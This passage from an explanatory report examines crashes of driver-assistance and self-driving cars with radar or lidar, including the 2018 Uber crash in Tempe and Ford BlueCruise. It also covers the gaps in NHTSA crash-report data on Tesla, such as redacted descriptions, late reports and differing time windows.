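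### Crashes of cars with radar or lidar

There seems to be no comparable public series of visibility crashes for cars with lidar, but individual investigations show that extra sensors do not guarantee a timely warning.

Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, uses cameras and radar. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the system in January 2025, after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles in 2024. According to the agency, Ford designed the system's cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 miles per hour or more, to avoid braking for false detections.

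The clearest case with lidar is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and the NTSB found that its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. By the formula above, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would have needed a warning 3.9 seconds before the impact, so there was enough time to give one.

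Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The safety driver had been looking away from the road.

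The sensors in Tempe worked in the dark, as advocates of lidar would expect, but the driver still got no usable warning. In glare, too, a second sensor only gives the software a chance to react. Suppressing false alarms delayed the system's response in Tempe, which is one reason NHTSA's question to Tesla about such tuning matters.

Driverless taxis with lidar have no driver to warn. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The objects were thin or hard to classify, and the recall did not concern glare or darkness.

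### What the crash reports leave out

Most of the Tesla cases come from NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* cites Electrek's count of 4,669 such reports from Tesla in the agency's data since 2019, 69 of them marked as fatal.

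Few of the crash reports let outsiders tell whether a sensor was blind. According to Electrek, in 99.9 percent of its reports Tesla withholds the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating area. Two US senators wrote in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), that Tesla is the only company that regularly does this. Anyone should therefore be able to search the descriptions from Waymo and other companies for mentions of glare and fog.

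At 3:54 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, and three people died. Tesla reported that the car was travelling at 71 miles per hour with driver assistance on. A car at that speed needs about 151 metres to stop, so darkness may well have mattered. The public report does not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, whether it detected the lorry or whether it warned the driver. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with redacted records in November.

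Some crashes are missing from the record or appear in it late. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla may also receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication system, as the senators point out. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

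The time window also affects the count. Tesla's own safety statistics include a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's standing order uses a 30-second window. Suppose FSD warns a driver eight seconds before a collision, and the driver takes over 2.5 seconds later but still crashes. The order would cover this crash, but Tesla's statistics would leave it out because FSD had been off for 5.5 seconds. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA used a 15-second window for the visibility investigation.

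Even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and nobody has published how many miles FSD covers in glare, fog or dust. Tesla said in April 2026 that its customers had driven almost 10 billion miles with FSD. Dividing nine incidents by that distance gives about one per billion miles. If only one mile in a hundred has poor visibility, the rate in those conditions is nine per 100 million miles, and if only one in a thousand does, it is 90 per 100 million. Unreported crashes would raise these figures. Comparing them with the rate for human drivers would also require knowing how often people crash in the same conditions.

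The visibility cases also provide little evidence about darkness, because NHTSA's definition covers conditions that the car cannot clear, and the agency notes that headlights may deal with darkness. The older and larger record on Autopilot is not limited to poor visibility. Of 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle in the car's path. In 59 crashes, the agency found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, slightly more than the 4.6 seconds needed at 65 miles per hour. Many of those drivers could have stopped without any warning if they had been watching.

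A report that driver assistance was on does not establish that it caused the crash. In 2026, the NTSB examined a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. It found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. NHTSA has described a pattern in the nine visibility incidents but has not yet published a finding on the cause of any single crash.
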